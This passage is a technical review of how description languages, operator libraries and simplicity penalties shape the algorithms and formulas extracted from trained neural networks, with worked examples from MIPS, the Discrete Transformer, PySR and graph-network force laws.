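# How primitives, program languages and simplicity penalties shape the algorithms extracted from neural networks

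## What an extraction method searches, and what can bias the search

Mechanism extraction recovers the algorithm that a trained neural network carries out and states it explicitly, as a formula, a program or a description. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples. A network can learn to add binary numbers without error even though nobody wrote an addition procedure into it, and its numbers look nothing like such a procedure. Extraction is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks. Much of the method used in extraction comes from program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that meet a specification, and symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit input-output data.

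Before any such search starts, someone must choose which operations a description may contain and how to rank correct descriptions. The extracted algorithm depends on these choices as well as on the network.

### What it means for a network to compute something

A network is a chain of simple numerical operations arranged in layers. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, so they change with each input. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each unit, or neuron, multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

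Two such neurons can compute the absolute value of x, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). Anyone who looked at the two weights, 1 and −1, could write down |x|.

A recurrent network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the tokens of a text together. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention layers move information between token positions, MLP layers process it at each position, and both add their results to a shared vector, the residual stream, which later layers read.

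"This network computes addition" can mean that its outputs are always the correct sums, or that its intermediate activations correspond to the steps of a particular method of adding. An extracted mechanism makes the second claim, so it has two parts, an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the algorithm the "what" and the mapping the "where".

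### From recorded activations to a program

Most extraction methods follow roughly the same steps. The researcher chooses a component, records its values on many inputs, turns those values into variables, searches a language for descriptions of how the variables depend on one another, ranks the candidates and tests the highest-ranked one.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. For a given task, MIPS first looks for the smallest RNN that reaches 100% test accuracy, then rewrites its weights into a simpler form that leaves the outputs essentially unchanged. Next, it records the hidden states. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded points fell into four tight clusters, which the researchers interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. Once every cluster has a label, the network reduces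 to a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula for the table. The resulting program is the standard ripple-carry adder, which sets the new digit to the XOR of the carry and the two input digits, and sets the new carry to 1 when those three bits sum to more than 1. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks in a benchmark.

The steps are not fully separate. The four clusters don't determine which one is "00" and which is "01", so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. The preference for short programs therefore also helps to choose the variables.

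*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) runs the search in the opposite direction, starting with a complete translation of a transformer into a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps behave linearly, but it is exponentially large and unreadable. The method then cuts the parts whose removal barely affects the output, and replaces learned matrices and functions with ready-made ones from a library where it can. Huang and colleagues accept the resulting program if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the original network's at every position that counted in training.

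### Hypothesis spaces and the need for bias

A primitive is an operation that a description language takes as given. Addition, XOR and "attend to the previous token" can all be primitives. A set of primitives with rules for combining them makes a small programming language, usually called a domain-specific language (DSL). The language, the available variables and any size limit together determine the hypothesis space, which is the set of all descriptions the method could return.

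These spaces grow quickly. For functions on integers, MIPS uses a brute-force solver that tries formulas of up to six symbols. It has six one-input operations, including negation, absolute value and "add 1", and four two-input operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder). With two variables and no constants, that grammar allows 2 formulas of one symbol, 88 of three symbols and 57,792 of six. A language must therefore be broad enough to cover the tasks of interest but small enough to search, a trade-off that Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) explain in their survey, *Program Synthesis*.

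Data alone rarely narrow such a space to one member. Flash Fill, the spreadsheet tool that infers text transformations from examples, may have millions of programs consistent with the single example that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", so the programs have to be ranked. Gulwani and colleagues note that the usual proxy for quality is the size of the program's syntax tree, on the assumption that small programs tend to be faster, more readable and more general. As a counterexample, they give a program that ignores its input and always prints the same constant, which has size 1.

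The search can therefore be biased in two ways. A restriction bias excludes answers that the language cannot express. A simplicity prior ranks the answers that it can express and favours those that are simple by the prior's measure. Gordon and desJardins (1995) made this distinction in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. They use "representational bias" for the choice of language and primitive terms, and "procedural bias" for whatever determines the order of the search, including a preference for simple hypotheses. They call a representational bias strong if it leaves a small space, and correct if that space contains the target. The two properties are independent, and searching a small space that misses the target will still often yield a best candidate.

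*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) gives a clear example of an incorrect bias. A program must learn which integrals a certain solution method can handle. The integrals of the fifth and seventh powers of cosine are positive examples, and the right concept is "odd powers", but the program's description language has a term for integers and none for odd integers. Once the program sees a suitable negative example, no description in the language fits the data, so it cannot learn the concept from any number of examples.

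Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The need for biases in learning generalizations*, that a learner cannot do without bias. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the examples. Without such a basis, a learner can do no better than random guessing on cases it has not seen.

The argument can be checked on a small case, the 16 functions from two bits to one bit. If a learner has seen three of the four rows (0,0 gives 0; 0,1 gives 1; 1,0 gives 1), only OR and XOR remain, and they disagree about the fourth row, 1,1. Both fit the observations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the language and any preference for short formulas. A language with only AND and OR cannot express XOR, so the answer must be OR. If NOT is added, both can be expressed, but OR needs three symbols and the shortest XOR formula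 needs eight, so a preference for short formulas still selects OR. If XOR is also made a primitive, the two tie.

Extraction is easier than learning in one respect, because we can run the trained network to get the fourth row of the truth table. For two bits, that determines the function, but every function still has endlessly many descriptions. And if a network has a large input space, we can't run it on every input.

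### The parity of two bits

The parity of two bits x and y is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The table gives four ways to write it. Each occurrence of a variable, constant or operator counts as one node in the formula's tree.

| Primitives used | Description | Nodes | Value at x = y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | x XOR y | 3 | not defined |
| AND, OR, NOT | (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) | 8 | not defined |
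| arithmetic | x + y − 2xy | 9 | 0.5 |
| subtraction, absolute value | abs(x − y) | 4 | 0 |

All four agree on every pair of bits. A method that ranks them by size returns XOR if XOR is in the library, and the absolute difference if it is not. The six-symbol limit of the MIPS integer solver allows the absolute difference but excludes the nine-node polynomial. The polynomial is not the shortest arithmetic version, since (x − y) × (x − y) also gives parity on bits and takes seven nodes. Counting nodes is a crude measure, but formal description length, in bits, also depends on the language.

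The same thing happens in the programs that Michaud and colleagues print. For the running parity of a bit string, MIPS returned a single XOR. For the parity of the number of zeros, which is nearly the same task, it returned a test of whether two bits sum to 0 or 2. This is a roundabout check that the bits are equal, and MIPS produced it because one of the forms it tries, for functions that ignore the order of their inputs, is a condition on the sum.

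A third task is to compute the running parity of the number of positions where two bit strings both contain a 1. The update rule, a XOR (b AND c), has five nodes. MIPS returned a four-clause expression in AND, OR and NOT with 28 nodes. It could evidently output XOR, but according to the paper, its only general-purpose form for Boolean functions is a list of the input combinations that give 1. The shortcut of writing the function in terms of the sum of its inputs did not apply, because this function depends on their order. The long formula is correct, but a reader could easily miss that it describes a parity computation.

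### Same outputs, different steps

A description of a network is a behavioural match if it produces the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful if its steps match the network's internal steps. Olah explains the difference with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list through quite different steps.

Parity shows what an investigator can and cannot learn from outputs alone. A network of two neurons can compute it as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). When x and y are bits, all four descriptions in the table match this network perfectly. But the network accepts any numbers, and at x = y = 0.5 it returns 0 while the polynomial gives 0.5, which rules out the polynomial. Other descriptions agree on every input. The expression max(x, y) − min(x, y) equals |x − y| for all real numbers, yet it describes a procedure that first finds the larger and the smaller input.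 Distinguishing the two requires changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts.

Méloux and colleagues counted the descriptions that fit a real trained network, an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR with random noise added to the inputs. Up to a tree depth of three, there are 56 distinct formulas in AND, OR and NOT that compute XOR. The researchers picked two and searched for groups of neurons whose activations behaved like each formula's intermediate values, including under interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula. They also searched starting from the network rather than a formula, and listed all 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own. Each subnetwork allowed on average 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

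Many of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, so not all of them are rival algorithms. Such a small network trained on such a small task may also be an extreme case. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But larger networks had more, and the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 perfect subnetworks. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one in these experiments. A strict enough ranking rule could always do so, but Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

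A simplicity prior can also produce a mechanism that the network does not have, as Olah showed with a constructed example in a preliminary note. The network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. A transcoder, a substitute layer trained to reproduce the original's outputs with as few active units as possible, learned almost exactly the right pieces, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each coordinate. Olah then made one particular input, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned a unit that responds to that input and outputs the whole answer for it. The penalty favours this memorised shortcut because it uses one active unit instead of three, although the original network treats that input like any other. The effect required both the repetition and the penalty, and it grew with the product of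 the two. Training the transcoder to match the original layer's derivatives as well as its outputs removed the false unit, but left the units for those three coordinates slightly inaccurate.

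## Turning activations into bits, integers or real numbers

A formula needs variables, but a trained network's activations are long lists of decimal numbers. Before searching for a formula, the researcher has to decide whether those numbers represent bits, integers or real quantities. This choice rules out many formulas, because XOR applies only to bits, the remainder operation applies to integers, and a running average is awkward to write using bits or integers.

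### Dividing a hidden state into regions

An old approach treats a recurrent network as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and an output for each state. Running parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies this task, gives a simple procedure for extracting a machine from a network. The procedure treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a state of the machine and records which state follows when another 0 or 1 arrives. It then merges states whose activation vectors are the same, since the network will treat them identically from then on. In practice two vectors are rarely exactly equal, so someone has to choose how close they must be for their states to be merged. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability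 of Finite State Machines* (2020) makes the general point that every such extraction divides the space of hidden states into regions, directly or indirectly.

Dividing a system's states into regions can create structure that the system lacks. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) describes a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is left of a line and "r" if it is right of it. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Describing the records from wheels of many speeds requires a context-free grammar, because the grammar has to match the length of one run against the other. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, each turn gives three matched runs and a context-free grammar is no longer enough, so the same wheels appear to carry out a more complex kind of computation.

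Small regions do not always help. Kolen also ran a network with three state units from a thousand starting points, all inside a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs began to differ at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the full range of states that the network visits. A machine built from regions of this space would look random, although the network is deterministic. By the standard definition in automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, so closeness is not enough. Kolen allows that none of this matters to an engineer who wants a working machine and will throw the network away, but it does matter if the machine is supposed to explain the network.

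### How MIPS chooses its variables

MIPS, the system that recovered the ripple-carry adder, makes the choice automatically. The coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary, since rotating or stretching them doesn't change the network's behaviour if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. Michaud and colleagues therefore first apply five transformations that bring the weights towards a standard form, in which the hidden variables interact as little as possible. The last transformation rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

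The transformations make a large difference for a network that sums the last five numbers. Without them, MIPS produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198 and 483, with updates like "b − c − d − e + x + 480". Few readers would recognise the algorithm in it. With the transformations, MIPS produced a program from the same network in which each variable holds one of the last five inputs, the values move along one place at every step, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

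If the hidden states form 2^b clusters after the cleanup, MIPS can read them as b bits. There are (2^b)! possible labellings, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so trying them all is hardly practical beyond three bits. MIPS solved the parity of the last two bits and of the last three, but failed on the last four. That task needs 16 states, so the failure is consistent with this limit, although the paper does not give a cause.

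Most of the 24 labellings for two bits differ only by swapping the bits or exchanging 0 and 1, which leaves three distinct ones. In the adder, MIPS selected the output digit and the carry as its two bits. It could have kept the carry and replaced the digit with a bit that is 1 when digit and carry differ, and the program would still add correctly. At each step, the replacement bit becomes 1 unless the old carry and the two input digits are all equal, and the output is this bit XOR the new carry. MIPS selects the standard version only because it is shorter. It does not use the geometry of the four clusters, which form a parallelogram whose sides would be some evidence about which two bits the network uses.

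The number of clusters also affects the length of the extracted program. A program that takes the AND of two bit strings, position by position, needs no memory, but MIPS returned one with two state bits. The update for one of them is a six-clause formula that depends partly on the previous step. Tracing the program by hand shows four states. Three of them output 0 and lead to the same later outputs, so they are a single state by the definition above. Merging them would have given a much shorter program.

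When the hidden states lie on a grid, MIPS converts them to integers. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with points at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so the points are 1.5k + 0.2 for the integers k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The activations fit equally well with a spacing of 0.75 and k = 2, 4, 8 and 10, or with an offset of 1.7 and k = 0, 1, 3 and 4. Taking the greatest divisor as the spacing favours small integers, but the offset and the direction of counting remain arbitrary and affect the extracted programs. For example, MIPS's program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

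Trained networks never give a perfect grid, so MIPS tries many error tolerances and scores each resulting grid by its description length, which here is the size of the integers plus the size of the remaining errors. A finer grid leaves smaller errors but needs larger integers. A preference for simplicity therefore also helps to choose the variables.

### From lookup tables to formulas

When the lookup tables hold integers, MIPS first checks whether a linear formula fits. If none does, it runs its brute-force search. That search can use arithmetic, absolute value and a delta function, which gives 1 for an input of 0 and 0 otherwise. It can also use an operation called H, which is probably a step function, though the paper does not define it.

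MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, mostly those that need little searching. In the journal version of their paper, Michaud and colleagues list the part of MIPS responsible for each task. A count from that list shows that linear regression solved 17 of its 18 tasks, the Boolean method 10 of 15, and the formula search 5 of 27. Michaud and colleagues did not expect MIPS to solve the remaining two tasks.

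The formula search did best where a primitive nearly matched the task. It found delta(c − b) for testing whether two numbers are equal and (a + b) % 3 for the running sum modulo 3. It failed on the running maximum and minimum, probably because the solver's operators and length limit rule out the formulas they need, though the paper doesn't discuss these cases. The usual formula for a maximum, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, needs division, which the solver lacks. A version with a step function, a + (b − a) × H(b − a), takes ten symbols, and the limit is six. These limits don't explain why MIPS also failed on sums modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which have the same five-symbol form as the sum modulo 3 if the constants are available.

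Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures they analysed to two main causes, one of which is noise. In the task |current| − |previous|, the hidden states lie close to a grid, but a few entries of the lookup table contain the wrong integer. A person can still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS can't because its solver accepts only formulas that match all 100 data points it checks.

The other cause is continuous computation, which made MIPS fail on the majority tasks, where the goal is to find the most frequent value. A program could solve these with integer counters, but according to the paper the networks stored the information in continuous variables. For example, suppose a network tracks the fraction of ones so far. Over sequences of up to ten items, this fraction can be 1/2, 2/7, 5/9 and so on, and the coarsest grid that contains all the possible values has a spacing of 1/2520.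 We could still write the states as integers, but they would run into the thousands, and their update rule would be hard to recognise as an average.

Besides testing the binary adder program, Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language with built-in theorem proving, and proved that it adds ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, whose connection to the network still depends on the clusters, the labels and the tests.

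### Real-valued variables in the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding hidden states by building a network whose variables are separate real numbers from the start. The network is called the Discrete Transformer because its connections become discrete during training, though its values stay continuous.

The model's residual stream is a list of single numbers, and each component appends its result as a new entry instead of adding it to a shared vector. Each component also learns which entries to read. Early in training, each of its inputs is a weighted mixture of entries. A "cooling" schedule gradually concentrates the weights until each input reads a single entry.

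An attention head in this network can only copy a number from one position to another. After training, the researchers compare each head with two permitted patterns, copying from a fixed distance back and copying the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Each small MLP normally reads two numbers and returns one. PySR, an evolutionary search for formulas, fits an expression to each MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. The researchers then work backwards from the network's output, replacing every variable with its copy rule or formula until only the original inputs remain.

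After rounding, the resulting programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. They also worked on five continuous tasks that MIPS cannot represent, with root-mean-square errors ranging from 4 × 10⁻⁷ for an exponential moving average to 0.009 for the height of a falling object. The worst results were an accuracy of 0.67 on binary division by 3 and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field.

MIPS also failed on those two tasks, but apparently for a different reason, which a table of accuracies doesn't show. The Discrete Transformer's programs had root-mean-square errors of 0.469 on division and 10.6 on the magnetic task, which equal the square roots of the networks' training losses, 0.220 and 112. So the networks had never learned the tasks, and the programs reproduced their mistakes. MIPS started with recurrent networks that solved both tasks, but it could not turn those networks into programs.

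The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, which is reasonable for a test of extraction alone. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from that benchmark, but kept only those whose true rule can be written with PySR's default operators, such as addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they left out the palindrome test. For nonlinear tasks they also added operators such as ReLU to the library. The figure of 20 out of 24 therefore measures how often the method succeeds when the language is known to contain an answer, and nobody knows this in advance for an unfamiliar network.

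### Different types, different formulas

Some tasks appear in both papers, so we can see how the data type affects the result, although the networks for those tasks also differ.

| Task | MIPS: bits and integers | Discrete Transformer: real numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the last two bits | x XOR y | x + y − 2xy |
| AND of two bits | two state bits, one with a six-clause update | a linear part plus a multiple of (x − 0.49)/(y − 0.52) |
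| Running sum modulo 3 | (a + b) % 3 | a linear part plus two reciprocals |

The parity formula, the nine-node polynomial from the earlier comparison, contains a product, but the MLP it describes probably doesn't multiply. If the MLP uses ReLU, the paper's example, its output is piecewise linear and cannot equal a product throughout any region. The formula and the MLP agree on the four pairs of bits in the data, but must disagree at some points between them.

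Even the choice between multiplication and division is nearly arbitrary here. When y is a bit, dividing by y − 0.5 gives the same result as multiplying by 4(y − 0.5), so PySR could have used a quotient for parity or a product for AND and fitted the data just as well.

The formula for the sum modulo 3 shows what can happen outside the data. Let s be the previous remainder plus the new number. With similar terms combined and coefficients rounded, the extracted formula is

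0.90 + 0.16s − 0.66/(s + 0.59) + 0.56/(2.53 − s).

It rounds to the correct remainder for s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the only possible values if every input is 0, 1 or 2. At s = 5 it rounds to 1, but the remainder is 2. The formula from MIPS works for all integers, so it is clearly the better statement of the task. But it might be the worse description of a network that learned from small inputs, because such a network could easily be wrong at s = 5 too. Running the network on larger inputs would test this.

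### Steering the program through the architecture

Zhang and colleagues also changed the architecture on purpose, to see whether the network would learn a different algorithm. One of their tasks is to output the larger of the last two numbers. The standard network used an MLP, and its formula simplifies to

max(x_t, x_{t−1}) = x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}).

In words, this takes the previous number and adds the difference if the current one is larger. Without MLPs, the network learned to do the whole task with attention, and the extracted program became "copy the largest value in a window of two". The attention head still has to compare the numbers to select which one to copy, but the program looks simpler because the comparison now happens inside a primitive.

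Their other experiment uses a simulated spring. At each step the force is the input minus the position, the velocity grows by the force, and the position grows by the velocity. Write x_t for the input and y_t for the position. The old velocity is y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}, so the new position is

y_t = y_{t−1} + (y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}) + (x_t − y_{t−1}) = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t.

The network normally learns this rule. The researchers then masked the two most recent positions, y_{t−1} and y_{t−2}, so that the network could not use them. It learned a different rule:

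y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}.

The new rule comes from substituting the standard rule for the previous step, y_{t−1} = y_{t−2} − y_{t−3} + x_{t−1}, into the standard rule for y_t. The two y_{t−2} terms cancel. Conversely, the new rule implies the standard one only if the starting values are consistent with it, as they are when everything starts at zero.

The two rules always agree on normal sequences, but we can distinguish them with an intervention. If we add 1 to y_{t−1} and leave everything else unchanged, the next output should rise by 1 under the standard rule and stay the same under the other.

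MIPS found the standard rule in yet another form. Its spring program stores two integers, 64 minus the current position and 57 plus the previous position, whereas a physics student would probably have chosen velocity as the second variable.

When MIPS relabels its clusters, it changes the description of the network but not the network itself. Zhang and colleagues do change the network when they remove MLPs or mask positions. The modified network has a different algorithm, which the new program may describe accurately.

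Restrictions can also stop a network from learning an algorithm that the language allows. With two inputs per MLP, the Discrete Transformer failed on the parity of the last three bits, with an error of 0.469. With three inputs, the error fell to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A two-layer network could solve the task with two XORs in sequence, each taking two inputs, but training did not find this solution.

### From purpose-built networks to ordinary ones

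A program extracted from a Discrete Transformer shows that an algorithm solves the task and that this architecture can learn it. An ordinary transformer may not learn the same algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it does. Their two attention patterns can't average over many positions, as ordinary heads can. For a task that requires the mean of all numbers so far, the researchers had to let a head keep its soft weights and had to add the mean as a new operation. MIPS is closer to ordinary practice, but it selects the smallest recurrent network that solves each task, and a larger one might work differently.

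*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* provides some evidence about how far such findings carry over. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform it. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same training loss.

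One circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head turns the result into a yes or no. Since the average shrinks as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the behaviour extends beyond sparse models, but it doesn't show that dense models use the same mechanism, because any mechanism that weakens with length would produce the same error.

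The bracket signal would also be hard for the methods above to handle. Its size encodes the nesting depth, so a single bit would lose information. Gao and colleagues report that some of their other features can't be reduced to on or off either. The signal is roughly a count divided by the length of the text, so its values wouldn't map neatly onto integers. The two default patterns of the Discrete Transformer also don't allow the averaging that produces the signal.

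For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model they picked a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quote. When they changed its value and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model and hand-picked channels, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

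Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

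## Operator libraries in symbolic regression

PySR's formula for the running sum modulo 3 used two reciprocals because its library had division but no remainder operation. Every symbolic regression program can only build formulas from the operators in its library, but researchers can edit that library, and often the complexity penalty for each operator, and repeat the search on the same network. This makes the library's effect fairly easy to observe.

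### How PySR searches

PySR starts from a table of a network component's recorded inputs and outputs and does not use the network's weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the rest of the procedure.

PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. It starts with small random trees, divided into populations that evolve separately. In each round it draws a few trees from a population, usually takes the one with the best score, and modifies a copy of it. The modification might swap + for ×, alter a constant, insert a node or replace a branch with a single variable. Occasionally PySR exchanges branches between two trees instead. The new tree replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, which helps keep the search from settling too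 early on one kind of formula.

After each long run of such changes, PySR simplifies the trees algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify after every change because a redundant formula can be a step towards a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which simplifies to 0 but is one change away from x·x − x·y.

PySR keeps the most accurate formula found so far at each level of complexity. Those that are more accurate than every simpler formula form the Pareto front. By default, complexity is the number of nodes in the tree, but users can set a different complexity for each operator. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its user can interpret most easily. A dilogarithm, for example, is familiar to a particle physicist but strange to someone who studies fluids. Users can also add their own operators, and PySR treats a Bessel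 function the same way as addition, except in algebraic simplification.

### Picking one formula from the front

PySR's rule for choosing a single formula compares each one on the front with the next simpler one. If formula j has loss L_j (a measure of its error) and complexity C_j, then

score_j = −log(L_j / L_{j−1}) / (C_j − C_{j−1}).

Each formula's score is the drop in log loss per added unit of complexity, and the formula with the highest score is selected. Halving the loss with two extra nodes gives a score of 0.35, whether the loss was large or small to begin with.

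The complexity assigned to each operator can determine which formula is selected, as in an example from *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026). SymTorch is a package that applies PySR to parts of neural networks. The network in this example predicts how particles accelerate under an inverse-square force, and the formulas describe one of its internal signals. Δx and Δy are the separations between two particles, r is their distance, and m₂ is the mass of the second. The table omits the overall scale and an added constant, but the complexities include them. The last two columns show the results for the same formulas if each multiplication adds 2 to the complexity instead of 1.

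| Formula | Loss | Complexity | Score | Complexity if × costs 2 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 14 | 0.146 | 19 | 0.097 |
| m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 16 | 0.340 | 21 | **0.340** |
| m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 18 | **0.354** | 24 | 0.236 |
| (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 20 | 0.012 | 26 | 0.012 |

The third formula is selected under the original complexity weights. Its factor of 0.59 requires one more multiplication than the second formula, so the second is selected when multiplication has a weight of 2, even though its loss is twice as high. Both are inverse-square laws, but they give the signal different directions. The third formula as printed in the paper is two nodes short of its stated complexity, presumably because the overall scale is missing. The calculation assumes this. A new search with the new weights might also find formulas that are not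 in the table.

### How the library sets the size of the search

Consider formulas with exactly five two-input operations. Their trees have six leaves, and there are 42 ways to arrange the branches. If the library has k operations and each leaf is one of two variables, the number of trees is

42 × k⁵ × 2⁶.

Formulas with five operations and the variables x and y can form 86,016 trees if the library has two operations, such as + and ×, and 2,752,512 if it has four. Doubling the library therefore makes the search space 32 times larger. With nine operations per formula, the same doubling makes it 512 times larger, from about 2.5 billion trees to 1.3 trillion. These counts include x + y and y + x as different trees, so there are fewer distinct functions, but they leave out constants, which can take any real value.

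PySR samples formulas from this space instead of enumerating them all, so a larger library spreads the same number of trials over more formulas. But a new operator can also shorten the target formula. For example, 1/r³ takes six nodes when written with multiplication and inverse, as inv(r·r·r), but only three with a cube operator, as inv(cube(r)). Whether a new operator helps therefore depends on whether the target uses it, which is why Cranmer recommends operators that are common in the field under study, such as exponentials in epidemiology.

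Cranmer tested PySR on nine laws that scientists originally found from data. PySR recovered seven of them in all five trials, including Kepler's third law and Newton's law of gravitation, but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. Cranmer considered the choice of selection rule somewhat arbitrary, so a trial counted as a success if the law appeared anywhere on the Pareto front. This is a fair way to compare search programs, but the selection rule matters much more with an unfamiliar network, because nobody knows which formula on the front to look for.

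### Methods with a fixed list of functions

SINDy, short for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics, searches a much narrower space. It writes an equation as a weighted sum of fixed terms, for example

dx/dt = w₁ + w₂x + w₃y + w₄x² + w₅xy + …,

and looks for a good fit in which most of the weights are zero. Only the weights are unknown, so the search reduces to a form of regression. But SINDy cannot multiply or nest the terms on its list, and it cannot adjust a constant inside one. If the list contains exp(−t) and the right answer is exp(−2t), SINDy has to approximate the answer with other terms.

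Limiting the terms a formula can contain can be useful. The Lorenz system is a chaotic system of three equations with no terms above second degree. Tan and colleagues embedded it in ten-dimensional data and trained a network to compress the data to three coordinates and predict how they change. They then fitted formulas to the MLP that makes the predictions, using only +, − and ×. The compression is linear, and a linear change of coordinates cannot raise the degree of the Lorenz equations, yet two of the three extracted formulas contain third-degree terms. A SINDy list of terms up to second degree would have ruled out those two formulas.

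That would help someone who wants the Lorenz equations, but perhaps not someone who wants to know what the MLP does, since the MLP only approximated the true dynamics. On held-out data from the original trajectory, the formulas had nearly twice the network's squared error (15.65 against 8.18), but they predicted better than the network on average over 200 trajectories from new starting points.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, build list matching into the network design. Every connection has its own learned curve, a function of one variable, and every node adds up the curves that reach it. After training, the user compares each curve with a list of functions such as x², sin, exp and log. The user can shift and stretch each candidate f into c·f(ax + b) + d, and then replaces the curve with the best match.

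The design affects the formulas as much as the list does. Addition is the only operation that combines two inputs, so the network has to build a product indirectly, for example as

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

A curve can also closely match more than one function on the list. The stretched cosine (2/a²)(1 − cos(ax)) approaches x² as a becomes small. With a = 0.1 and x between −1 and 1, the two curves differ by less than 0.001. If both functions are on the list, slight noise makes them hard to tell apart, and the choice depends on a preference for one over the other.

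### Force laws from graph networks

Much of the current work follows *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which extended the approach of *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019). Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under known forces and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations. In these networks, one MLP computes a "message" for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages reaching each particle, and a second MLP turns the sum into an acceleration.

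Forces add up as the messages do, which restricts what the messages can be. Ignoring mass, if the second MLP turns a single message into the correct force, then for several neighbours it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, so it must be linear in the messages. If the messages also have as many components as the forces, the MLP is invertible, and each message must be a linear transformation of the true force.

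The researchers compared several ways of training on eight problems (four force laws, each in two and three dimensions). With 100 message components and no further constraint, symbolic regression never recovered the law. With only two or three components, matching the dimension of the problem, it recovered all eight. With a penalty on message size, it recovered six. The networks differed little in prediction error. For charged particles in two dimensions, the three networks had test errors of 49, 50 and 52, but only the one with two components yielded the force law. A network can therefore predict well even if no short formula describes any part of it.

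The search program for most of the printed formulas was Eureqa, an older tool. Its library included comparisons and a conditional operator, IF, which cost three times as much as addition. IF allowed the program to express a force that switches on at a distance of 2:

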